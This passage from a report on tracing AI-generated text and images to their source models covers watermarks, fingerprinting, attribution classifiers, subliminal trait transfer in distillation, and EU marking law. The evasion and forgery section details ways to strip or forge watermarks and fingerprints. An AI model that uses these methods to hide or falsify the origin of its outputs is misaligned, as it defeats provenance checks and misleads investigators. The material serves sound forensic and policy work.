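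The equivalent test for distillation is to train the student again without the teacher's answers, which requires the training data and much more computing. Checking the answers for harmful content takes less work but may miss the cause. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a trait can spread even after filtering has removed every meaningful reference to it.

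The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same base model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. So if the chatbot company trained its model on answers from the "uncensored" version, which shares its base, the behavior could have come from that version even if the answers looked harmless. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published study, the researchers chose simple traits, such as favorite animals, and don't yet know how the data carry them.

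## Can images and video be traced to an open generator?

Suppose the forum post about the heart drug also included a fake photograph of hospital pharmacists clearing the drug off their shelves. Current methods can often identify the base model behind a group of images, though less reliably from a single image. They can identify a particular fine-tune mainly when the investigator has examples of its images for comparison. Identifying an individual copy would require a watermark unique to that copy or some other record.

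An image gives the investigator more to work with than the notice does. The notice has about 600 tokens, while a square image 1,024 pixels wide has over 3 million color values, and viewers won't see small changes to them. The file may also contain metadata, such as the signed credentials described earlier. Some image programs also save the prompt, the settings and the model names there.

The list of possible sources is also longer. Many people customize image generators with LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), adapters that teach a base model a person, object or style. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a study of CivitAI, a model-sharing site, in which 15.27% of 221,304 models and related files were flagged as targeting real people. Users can also load several LoRAs at once, so an image may come from a combination that nobody has published.

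### A watermark in the decoder

Most open image generators work in two stages. A diffusion network starts with a small grid of random numbers and removes noise step by step until the grid represents a picture. A decoder then turns the grid into a full-size image. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, whose other half, the encoder, compresses images into such grids.

*The Stable Signature* (2023) describes a way to train the decoder to watermark every image it produces. The developer needs an extractor, a separate network that reads a string of bits from an image, and then follows these steps:

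1. Choose a string of bits, for example 48 of them, as the key.
2. Compress an ordinary training image with the encoder, then decode it twice, once with the original decoder and once with a trainable copy.
3. Run the extractor on the copy's image and measure how far the bits are from the key.
4. Adjust the copy to reduce that error while keeping its image close to the original decoder's.
5. Repeat this 100 times, with four images each time.

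Training a copy of the decoder to add the watermark takes about a minute on one graphics processor. The developer then releases that copy in place of the original. Unlike most text watermarks, this one doesn't depend on extra code that a user can leave out.

The developer can give each customer a different decoder by repeating the process with different keys. Making 100,000 decoders would take one processor about 69 days. There are 281 trillion possible 48-bit keys, but the test has to allow for a few wrong bits, so some unmarked images will match a key by chance. An investigator might accept a match when at least 41 of the 48 bits agree. If the bits read from an unmarked image are like coin flips, that image has about a 3 in 10 million chance of matching any one key. A check against 100,000 keys would then wrongly match about 3% of unmarked images. Requiring 43 matching bits would lower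 this to about 0.07%, but would miss more of the marked images that compression has damaged.

A match could therefore lead the investigator to one customer's copy, although that customer may have shared it. But if everyone downloads the same file, a match identifies only the decoder.

Because the watermark is in the decoder, it should survive a LoRA or a fine-tune that changes only the diffusion network. Replacing the decoder removes it, and makers of derivatives sometimes do this for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Hu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that fine-tuning the decoder can also remove the watermark with little loss of image quality.

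Some newer methods put the watermark in the diffusion network instead. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) describes a 48-bit watermark that is already present in the grid of numbers the decoder turns into pixels. Compared with AquaLoRA, an earlier 48-bit method, its extractor read more bits correctly, but image quality was slightly lower.

The best recent watermarks also withstand ordinary editing well. *WaveMark* (2026) reports that 98.84% to 100% of the watermark's bits were still correct after common changes to the image, including 99.75% after random cropping by half. These figures don't measure whether the watermark survives changes to the model.

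The investigator may have no watermark to test for, because Casper and colleagues found no mention of one in the documentation for the six image and video generators they surveyed.

### Traces in the fine texture

Generators also leave unintended traces. The decoder enlarges a small grid many times over, and filling in the missing pixels can produce faint, regular patterns. A classifier can learn these patterns from examples, without access to the model or the prompt.

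Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, cut each image into squares 64 pixels wide. A small neural network scored the possible generators for each square, and they averaged the scores over the whole image. This method identified the right generator for 98.9% of images from 25 models given the same prompts, and for 95.0% of images from 27 models in a more varied collection. In the first test, using a single square gave 91.9% accuracy.

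Livne and colleagues tested what the network relied on by combining the broad shapes and colors of one image with the fine texture of an image from another generator. The stronger they made the texture, the more often the network attributed the combined image to the texture's generator, even when the rest of the image was a real photograph or plain gray. The network therefore relied largely on texture, not on what the picture showed.

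Compression and blurring damage fine texture in particular. When the team removed the finer half of the detail, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 13.8%. Another version, trained on compressed, blurred or resized images, learned to use coarser patterns and scored 83.3% in the same test and 98.0% on undamaged images. But each training image had only one kind of damage, while a picture shared online may be resized, cropped and compressed several times.

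### Generators that are not on the list

Livne and colleagues also trained the network on 17 of the 27 generators and tested whether it would reject images from the other ten. They repeated this with five different selections and set the threshold to accept 95% of images from generators in the training set. The network rejected 96% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 when that model was missing from the training set. It rejected only 8% to 37% of images from four fine-tunes of SDXL, an earlier Stable Diffusion model, and usually assigned the rest to a related model in the training set.

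Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, tried to reduce such errors by testing several images from the same source together. Their method, LineagePrint, works as follows:

1. A network trained to tell real images from generated ones converts each image into a list of numbers.
2. The software keeps the combinations of those numbers that best separate the registered generators, meaning the ones for which it has examples.
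3. It averages the results over the set and subtracts the average for other generated images that have gone through the same processing.
4. It compares the result with each registered generator's average. If even the closest match is poor enough, it classifies the source as unseen.

To decide how poor is too poor, the software scores *N* other sets that are known to come from registered generators, with higher scores for worse matches. It then uses the *j*th lowest score as the cutoff:

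*j* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 sets and α at 5%, the cutoff is the 95th lowest score. A new set from a registered generator should score above the cutoff at most 5% of the time, provided that all the sets were chosen and processed the same way.

Chen and colleagues registered 12 generators and tested 29 others from 11 families, under ten kinds of processing, including JPEG compression, blurring and sharpening. With eight images per set, the AUC for separating unseen generators from registered ones was 0.89. At the 5% target, the method flagged 66% of sets from unseen generators and wrongly flagged 2% of sets from registered ones.

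With one image instead of eight, the AUC fell to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The investigator would therefore want more of the forger's pictures than the single pharmacy photograph. They would also need to be sure that all the pictures came from one generator, because adding two images from another source to a set of eight raised the false alarm rate to about 26%.

The false alarm rate also rose, to 35%, when the team set the cutoff using unprocessed images. In the hospital case, the investigator could avoid this by uploading images from known generators to the forum and downloading them again, so that the forum's software processes them all the same way.

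### LoRAs, fine-tunes and borrowed decoders

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could trace a derivative's images to its base model. They used 72 sets of 16 images for each derivative, with 17 base models registered. The table gives some results for two Stable Diffusion families and for FLUX.1, a family from Black Forest Labs.

| Derivative | How it differs from the base | Sets traced to the base |
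|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev with Turbo-Alpha | LoRA for generating images in fewer steps | 90% |
| FLUX.1-lite-8B | Distilled | 96% |
| FLUX.1-dev merged with FLUX.1-Krea-dev | Merge with a variant | 99% |
| AWPortrait-FL | Fine-tune | 4% |
| SD3.5-large-turbo | Distilled | 1% |
| DreamShaper-XL | Light fine-tune of SDXL | 100% |
| Animagine-XL-3.1 | Heavy anime fine-tune of SDXL | 0% |

In a separate test on older Stable Diffusion families, the method traced lightly changed derivatives and merges to their base in 551 of 576 sets, but it traced models with heavy style training in only 1 of 360. The type of change doesn't reliably predict how traceable a model is, since one distilled model in the table was easy to trace and another was almost impossible.

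The only LoRA in the table speeds up generation and doesn't teach a new subject or style. To test style more directly, the team trained LoRAs on photographs and anime for two base models. The base model accounted for 61% of the variation in the measurements, and the style for 24%. Traces of the base model can therefore remain after a LoRA changes a picture's appearance, but they don't identify the LoRA.

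The traces used for attribution also don't always come from the diffusion network. When the team turned Stable Diffusion 1.5's grids into pixels with version 2.1's decoder, LineagePrint attributed all 24 sets to version 2.1. Openjourney, a real fine-tune of version 1.5, has the same problem because it comes with a different decoder. LineagePrint traced it correctly only after the team restored the original decoder. Similarly, the method in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) tests an image against a particular autoencoder, and it was less able to separate three Stable Diffusion 3.5 models with identical autoencoders.

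The decoder seems to matter less in newer families. When Chen and colleagues passed images from SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 through another family's autoencoder, their method still traced 19 to 24 of every 24 sets to the original family. Image size was a bigger problem for SDXL. The method traced none of the sets of 512-pixel-wide images to SDXL, so a registry would need separate examples for each common size.

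A classifier can tell one fine-tune from another when all the candidates are known. Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026), in *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, trained one on images from SDXL and nine of its fine-tunes. It identified the right model for 99.0% of images made with types of prompts seen in training and 88.6% of images made with new types. Accuracy on the new types was 70.5% for Juggernaut XL, whose images people find hard to tell apart from those of another fine-tune.

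The conditions were favorable, with about 9,600 training images per model and the same generation settings and JPEG quality throughout. The test was also closed-set, and an investigator couldn't generate training images with a fine-tune or LoRA that the forger had kept private.

### Investigations of abusive images

Casper and colleagues report that modified open diffusion models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Much of the published evidence comes from metadata and offenders' discussions, not from traces in the pixels.

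The most detailed figures are in *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the internet. Its analysts examined 12,148 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum over 30 days, of which 3,512 were illegal. Only 1,675 of the 12,148 images, or 14%, had useful metadata. The metadata named the main model for 1,290 images, and at least 897 of those were made with a model that anyone could download. The others may have been made with models fine-tuned on abuse material. The public version of the report leaves out the models' names.

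IWF warns that the images with metadata probably came from only a few people, so the proportions may not apply to the rest of the forum. Many offenders routinely remove metadata.

Some files listed the prompt, model, LoRAs, settings and random seed, which could be enough to recreate the image almost exactly. If the pharmacy photograph still had this information, the investigator could use it to generate the image again and compare the two. A near-perfect match would be strong evidence that this exact combination of model and LoRAs was used, but it wouldn't show whose copy made the picture. With abuse images, this comparison would itself be illegal in the UK.

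IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders still prefer open models for making child sexual abuse images. Some forums ban users who try to make these images on cloud services, because the services could trace them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on one forum, including some that offenders had trained to produce likenesses of known victims. Finding a model on a forum doesn't show which images it made. If police seize a LoRA file, its metadata may include captions or filenames from the training images, which could connect the file to a particular victim's photographs.

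IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, and notes that many more open video models became available that year. The timing suggests that open models contributed to the increase, but it doesn't show which model made any particular video. The count also depends on where analysts looked and what the public reported.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-generated sexual images on the message board 4chan, assigned videos to specific models. The researchers ran a commercial detector, Hive AI, on five random frames from each video and took the most common result. For still images, they used the detector's top prediction. They left out edited photographs of real people, which such detectors often classify as real.

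Like any closed-set answer, a top guess names one of the candidate generators even if the true source is not among them. Testing five frames from one video is also less informative than testing five separate images. The frames often show the same scene and have gone through the same compression, so whatever causes an error in one frame may cause it in the others.

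## How well do these methods withstand evasion and forgery?

Most of the changes described so far had ordinary purposes, such as making a model smaller or better at medicine. Whoever faked the hospital notice has a reason to defeat attribution, and could try evasion or forgery. Evasion keeps tests from linking the notice to the model that wrote it. Forgery creates a false link to a model or company that had nothing to do with it. A method can resist one and fail against the other. For example, a watermark that survives heavy editing is hard to remove, but it also survives edits that change what the text says, so a forger could rewrite a company's watermarked text and the result would still be attributed to that company.

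An attacker's options depend on their level of access. With only the finished notice, they can rewrite it. With query access to a watermarked model, they can try to learn the watermark's pattern from the model's replies. With the weights, they can alter the model and control every prompt that reaches it and every reply that leaves it.

### Fingerprints on a hostile server

Suppose the popular open model has a planted fingerprint and the chatbot company wants to hide that it uses that model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They assumed that the company has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the secret prompts, and that the model's owner can only send queries. They also assumed that the company has no other model of the same quality, since otherwise it could use that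 one.

The tests covered ten fingerprinting schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of fingerprint queries that no longer identified the model.

| Kind of fingerprint | Schemes | Queries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized response to a secret prompt | Instructional Fingerprints, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, Implicit Fingerprints, FPEdit | 100% |
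| Invented facts, such as the hero of a novel that doesn't exist | EditMF | 94% |
| Prompt found by automated search | ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | 100% |
| Watermark in answers on one subject | Domain-Specific Watermarks | 65% |

The paper's abstract describes all ten schemes as completely bypassed, but these figures show that for only eight. Some of those eight failed less often when the owner accepted the secret response anywhere in the reply, not just at the start, with failure rates of 95% for Chain & Hash and about 90% for FPEdit. EditMF's failure rate fell to about 70% on a Llama model when the owner asked each question in four different ways.

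The attacks usually lowered the model's scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, math, science and trivia by less than 10%, and hardly at all for the three schemes with searched prompts. Those prompts look like gibberish, so a host can refuse them without affecting ordinary users. MergePrint, designed to survive merging, failed completely for this reason. LLMPrint also uses searched strings and might have the same weakness, though it was not among the ten schemes tested.

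Memorized responses are hard to protect because a model assigns them unusually high probability, which helps the host notice and block them. Developers could train the responses in less firmly, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase them more easily.

The subject-specific watermark held up best because it doesn't depend on one exact reply. The attack raised the median p-value for a single reply from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05 and reduced usefulness by 8%. An owner could still combine several replies. Ten independent replies, each with a p-value of 0.05, would have a combined p-value of about 0.000007 under the sum of logarithms used in the Lineup test. But a host that worked out the subject could block questions about it. A later version of the method, in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), was still detectable in all three test models after content filtering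 and paraphrasing. Nasery and colleagues used a different, statistical attack, so this result doesn't show whether the later version would survive it.

All of these attacks interfere with prompts or replies and leave the fingerprint in the weights. If a court obtained the chatbot company's model file, the investigator could run the model without the company's filters and try the secret prompts again. Until then, if a host has reason to hide copying, a query test that finds no match is only weak evidence that it didn't copy the model. A match is still informative, and not every copier takes precautions. In 2024, black-box tests by members of the public helped show that Llama3-V was an uncredited derivative of a Chinese model, and Llama3-V's makers withdrew it.

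### False claims of ownership

A dishonest developer could also make a false accusation by finding unusual replies that a rival's model already gives and claiming to have planted them as a fingerprint.

Chain & Hash tries to prevent this by using a cryptographic function to choose the secret responses, so the claimant can't pick them to match the rival model's outputs. Suppose the function chooses each response from a list of 256 words and the claimant presents ten questions. An unrelated model would give all ten chosen words with probability at most 1/256¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. Even a claimant who tried a billion sets of questions would have only about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of finding one that worked. FIT-Print, another method Nasery and colleagues cite, is also meant to resist false claims. Nasery and colleagues tested only evasion attacks, so the high failure rates for Chain & Hash don't mean that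 false claims against it would succeed.

The calculation doesn't cover a different false claim that open weights allow, in which someone could download a model, plant a fingerprint in the copy and then claim to have made the original. The fingerprint would be real, but the original wouldn't contain it. A dated copy of the original or a fingerprint registered before release would help settle the dispute.

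### Rewriting a watermarked text

An attacker who has only a watermarked text can ask another model to rewrite it. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on six text watermarks, each applied to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study aimed for a false positive rate of 1% and used an automatic judge to check whether the rewrites were still acceptable. The ranges below cover the three models.

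| Watermark | Detected watermarks that rewriting removed | Share of all texts that lost a detected watermark and stayed acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 67–88% | 57–78% |
| SynthID-Text | 81–97% | 76–85% |
| Four others | 69–100% | 40–82% |

If the detector missed a text's watermark even before the attack, the last column counts that text as a failure for the attacker. A low figure can therefore mean that the watermark was weak to begin with. The SynthID-Text results are for a version in a research toolkit, not Google's own service.

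Earlier studies often reported removal and text quality separately, which could make an attack look more useful than it was. One specialized attack removed 186 of 191 SynthID-Text watermarks from texts by two of the models, but only 49 of the results passed the quality check. Ordinary rewriting removed 178 of 192, and 170 of the results passed.

The forger may not need to rewrite anything if the open model has no watermark, or if fine-tuning has already weakened it.

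### The argument that removal is always possible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no watermark can be "strong". A strong watermark is one that an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase without making the output much worse. The proof assumes that the attacker has two tools. One judges whether a changed text still answers the original prompt as well as before. The other makes small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and can turn any good answer into any other over many steps.

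The argument goes as follows:

1. A prompt such as "write a hospital notice" has an enormous number of good answers. Only a small share of them can test positive for the watermark, or the detector would constantly flag innocent texts.
2. If the attacker keeps making random changes and rejects any that lower the quality, the text wanders among the good answers.
3. After enough changes, it is practically a random draw from those answers. The draw depends on the editing tool, not on the original text or the watermark's key.
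4. A detector with a 1% false positive rate will therefore flag the final text only about 1% of the time.

The number of changes needed is at most proportional to

(1/(1 − *g*)) × log(1/(π × ε))

Here π is the probability of the least likely good answer in the final draw, and ε is the largest deviation from a true random draw that the attacker will accept. *g* lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the text loses its connection to the starting point slowly. Raising *g* from 0.9 to 0.999 multiplies the limit by 100.

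The attacker doesn't need to have the key or even know which watermark the text contains. The final text must be as good as the original but need not mean the same thing. In tests on Llama 2 7B, the attack lowered the average z-score of the red-green watermark from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the resulting text only slightly worse than the original.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. To check how quickly a text loses its connection to its original, they changed texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two originals each came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests. The researchers also compared automatic quality judges with people's ratings of 795 changed texts. The best judge had an F1 score of 77%, so mistakes could build up over a long attack. Random-change attacks on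 three watermarks succeeded 26% of the time, but only 10% after people checked the quality of the results.

This reply doesn't refute the proof, which applies only if the attacker has both tools. It suggests that attackers' tools weren't good enough in 2025. Zhang and colleagues expected better models to make both assumptions easier to satisfy, and models have improved a lot since those tests. A text can also lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin. For example, a rewritten drug notice would still be recognizable as a notice about the same drug.

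The much higher removal rates in *MarkSec* may be partly due to its choice of watermarks and its reliance on an automatic judge. In tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, human review cut the success rate by more than half. A forger may accept even lower quality, since the notice only has to fool some patients.

Even if the proof applies to every watermark, weaker watermarks could still catch people who copy text without trying to hide its source. The proof also covers only removal, not forgery.

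### Forging a text watermark

The simplest forgery starts with a text that really has the watermark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes "piggyback" attacks, in which someone changes a few words to alter the meaning. Suppose a watermarked chatbot writes a 200-token notice that includes "Do not stop taking this drug", and someone deletes "not". Deleting one token can remove at most two green tokens from the count, that token and the one after it, which would lower the z-score from 4.9, as in the earlier red-green example, to about 4.6. The detector would still report the watermark, even though the chatbot had given the opposite advice.

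One proposed defense ties the watermark to the text's meaning. Researchers train the system so that the watermark survives edits that preserve the meaning but disappears when the meaning changes. A host that has kept a log could also produce the original wording.

A forger can instead try to learn the watermark and write new text that contains it. *MarkSec* includes a small test of two such attacks on the red-green watermark, with 100 texts in each of four setups. One attack had access to the model's token scores. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of its texts, though only 47% to 64% were both accepted and of acceptable quality. The other attack used only samples of text, and the detector accepted at most 1% of its output. A host might therefore make forgery harder by not returning token scores, although two attacks are too few to be sure.

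Newer attacks may not need them. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on just 100 pairs of human-written texts and watermarked rewrites. The model fooled the PF-Watermark detector 62% of the time, compared with 6% for an earlier method trained on 10,000 examples. *DITTO* (2025) forges watermarks by distilling a watermarked model, so that the student inherits the watermark and its texts appear to come from the teacher. According to the paper, this works both on watermarks that favor certain tokens and on those that change how the software picks a token.

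Gloaguen and colleagues consider watermark forgery a lesser problem for open models. Anyone who has the weights can get the model to write harmful text with a genuine watermark, so there is little reason to forge one. Since all copies normally share one key, there is no individual user to impersonate. But a forged watermark could lead an investigator to the wrong model family, and impersonation would matter if each customer or contributor had a separate key.

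### Altering an image's fingerprint

The faint traces that image generators leave are also vulnerable. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, attacked 14 methods that use these traces to identify which of 12 generators made a face image. They kept their changes to the images too small for people to see, and counted only images that the method had identified correctly before the attack. The table shows four of the methods. "Detector known" means that the attacker had full access to the method, while "generators known" means that the attacker knew only which generators it was choosing between.

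| What the method examines | Normal accuracy | Removal, detector known | Removal, generators known | Forgery, detector known | Forgery, generators known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98% | 100% | 78% | 99.6% | 6% |
| Noise left after smoothing the image | 67% | 100% | 10% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Differences from real images' pixels | 64% | 91% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| How fine detail fades | 79% | 99% | 99.8% | 26% | 26% |

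The most accurate method was also among the easiest to fool. Forgery was generally harder than removal, because a forger has to get an image attributed to one particular generator, while removal succeeds with any wrong attribution. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector or the generators could remove some fingerprints with mild compression, blurring, noise or resizing. Resizing alone worked on 99% of images against the last method in the table, but on none against the method that compares pixels with those of real images.

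The same researchers then designed a defense that relies on a secret key. In Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, the verifier uses the key to choose 32 of the 196,608 color values in an image and trains a separate network for each generator to predict them. The score for a generator is the average squared error:

*e* = (1/32) Σ (predicted value − actual value)²

The generator with the lowest error is the best match. Attackers may know all of this, but without the key they don't know which values the verifier will check. On the same 12 generators, accuracy was 99.2%. When attackers guessed the key and practiced on their own copy of the system, removal succeeded for 0.5% of images and forgery for 0.1%. The method was also 98.8% accurate on six versions of one generator that differed only in their training data and how the developers had varied it.

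These results assume that the key stays secret and that attackers can't submit images and see the verdicts. A public website for checking images would break the second assumption. Both papers also report tests only on small pictures of faces, so neither shows how well the methods would work on the pharmacy photograph.

Removing an image watermark may leave a recognizable trace. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for this by comparing images after watermark removal with ordinary unmarked ones. It cites separate work by Evennou and Kijak, who concluded that removal can leave a trace. Such a trace in the pharmacy photograph would suggest that someone had tried to hide the image's source, but it wouldn't identify the model that made it.

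### Evidence of removal and forgery

The percentages below come from different tests with different definitions of success, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | Evidence of removal | Evidence of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint queries with an expected response | Weights and control of the service | 94–100% of queries failed in the main results, about 70% in one more lenient check | No measured rate; Chain & Hash and FIT-Print are designed to resist false claims |
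| Fingerprint based on a watermark | Weights and control of the service | 65% of queries failed | No measured rate |
| Text watermark | Text alone for removal; the model's replies, and sometimes token scores, for learning the pattern | Rewriting removed 67–100% of detected watermarks; random changes succeeded 26% of the time, or 10% after human review | At most 1% for one attack on red-green and 98–100% for another; 62% on PF-Watermark |
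| Text watermark in open weights | Weights | Ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of it | Hardly needed, since anyone can make the model write marked text |
| Image fingerprint, detector known | Full access to the detector | 31–100%, depending on the method | 3% to almost 100% |
| Image fingerprint, generators known | Images from the listed generators | 2% to almost 100% | 0–26% |
| Image fingerprint with a secret key | Everything except the key and the detector's verdicts | 0.5% | 0.1% |

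## What do current laws require of model makers and hosts?

Companies create many of the records and marks described so far voluntarily, but laws now require some of them. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark its outputs in a machine-readable format and make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under their own name.

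A mark that meant only "AI made this" would satisfy that wording. From it, the investigator could learn that AI was involved in the hospital notice, but not which model family, derivative, service or user was behind it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty concerns the artificial origin of content, not who created it, and add that companies should not process information about the creator to mark content.

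The duty to mark outputs has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2, so those systems could lawfully produce unmarked text until then. Providers don't have to mark outputs generated before August 2. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

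The guidelines don't require a mark on grammar corrections, translations, source code or outputs that only machines process. The commands that the LAMEHUG malware obtained from a Qwen model would probably be exempt. The hospital notice would probably be exempt too if the forger had written it in another language and used a chatbot only to translate it.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues set out more detailed measures in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026. Signing this voluntary code is one way for companies to show that they comply with Article 50. The table lists the measures that matter most for attribution.

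| Measure | Status for signatories | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in plain text of more than 200 tokens | Required | That a signatory's system probably processed the text |
| Watermark and signed metadata in images, audio, video and document files | Required, with narrow exceptions | That AI generated or altered the file |
| Free detection tool | Required | Whether that company's system made or altered the content |
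| System name, company name and time | Encouraged | Which service produced the file, and when |
| Model identifier and version number | Optional | Which model produced the file |
| Logs or content fingerprints | Optional | Whether the output matches a stored one |
| Forensic detection | Optional | Whether unmarked content looks like the company's |

The hospital notice has about 600 tokens, so a signatory's chatbot would have to watermark it. The optional model identifier would be less useful, because the Code puts it in metadata, which plain text can't carry.

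A signatory's detector checks for the marks used in its own system, so a positive result normally points to a company, which is more than Article 50(2) requires. It may not do so when several companies share a marking technique, as the Code allows. Companies may restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts, including police, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable than for other content. On request, the company must provide a signed copy of a result with a hash of the tested content and the time of the test. This would help the investigator prove later which version of the notice they had checked.

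An investigator may currently have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can do this by building a shared detector, adopting a common way of sending queries, or putting a public "signpost" in the content to identify the right detector.

Logging is optional partly because of privacy. A signatory that keeps logs for this purpose must limit them to outputs, give users control over what it stores, and delete the logs once they are no longer needed. The Code creates no general duty to keep prompts, so even a company that follows it fully may have no record of who asked for the notice.

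Forensic detection recognizes AI content without relying on a deliberate mark, using features such as writing style or fine texture. Bontcheva and colleagues judged these methods not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. Their caution seems justified for identifying models from text, because the ATLAS classifier often assigned DeepSeek's writing to GPT.

### The proposal to mark open weights

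The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, went further on open models. It called for marking techniques to be encoded in their weights during training, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Is it all becoming clear* described this as an expectation for signatories that provide such models, and noted that the draft placed duties on models, while the Act places them on systems.

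The final Code only encourages model developers to implement watermarking "at the model level", so that companies building on their models can use it. The Code defines "model watermarking" as a watermark introduced while the system is generating content, so the watermark doesn't have to be in the weights. A developer could follow the recommendation by publishing watermarking code that users of an open model can leave out.

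To accommodate open-source licenses, the Code requires open-source developers only to advise users against deliberately removing metadata marks. Other signatories must prohibit this in their terms or documentation.

The first draft's proposal could have helped identify the family of a model running on a private computer, at least until fine-tuning weakened the mark. The final version largely leaves marking to the developer.

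### Open models and the systems built on them

The Act's distinction between a model and a system matters most for open weights. A model needs other components, such as a chat interface, to become a system that people can use. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of open-source systems have the same marking duty as providers of other systems. Someone who releases only a model has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to build in marking where feasible.

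The people who published the three altered versions in the hospital case would therefore have no duty to mark anything if they released only weights. The chatbot company would have to mark its outputs because it offers a complete system under its own name. It could use the original developer's watermark but would remain responsible for whether that watermark worked. If the company had signed the Code, it would also have to test its marking before launch and regularly afterward. It might find that fine-tuning on medical text had made the original watermark too weak and that it needed its own.

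The forum has no duty to mark AI content either, because it only displays what other people post. But the Commission strongly encourages such sites to preserve existing marks and help readers detect AI content.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. In its July 20 communication, the European Commission (2026) approved their content as a draft and postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, describes them as adopted, offers the translations, and announces no change to the July draft.

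### When a modifier becomes a provider

If someone modifies an existing generative system, for example by training it on new data, and puts it into service under their own name, they become the provider of the new system. The original provider remains responsible for the original system. This rule covers the chatbot company no matter how little it changed the model.

A stricter test determines who becomes the provider of a general-purpose *model* and takes on separate duties such as documentation. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the popular open model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the chatbot company would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion more, since fine-tuning uses about the same amount of computing per token. A medical fine-tune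 might use 100 million tokens, which is 50,000 times fewer. Merging and quantization usually involve little or no training, so people who do only that would hardly ever reach the threshold.

The documentation could show an investigator a model's lineage. The EU's 2025 code for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the code on marking, includes a standard form for it. The form has a field for the names and versions of any models the developer started from, and another for evidence of authenticity, such as a file hash. Regulators can request this information, but an ordinary investigator can't.

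Most of the models in this investigation would probably have no such form, because few modifiers pass the one-third test and the Act exempts many open-source models from this documentation. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any general-purpose model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Another new EU rule could make it important to identify exactly which derivative produced an output. Since December 2, 2026, the amended Act has banned systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The regulation's introductory text mentions misuse that gets around those measures "without significant technical modification".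 A regulator might therefore need to know whether an illegal image came from a developer's original system or from a heavily altered copy, but the ban doesn't require a mark that would distinguish the two.

### Incident reports

Companies may also have to report incidents. The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

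| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would the report name the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | It would identify the system, but perhaps not the base model |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Yes, if the developer follows the 2025 code for general-purpose AI |
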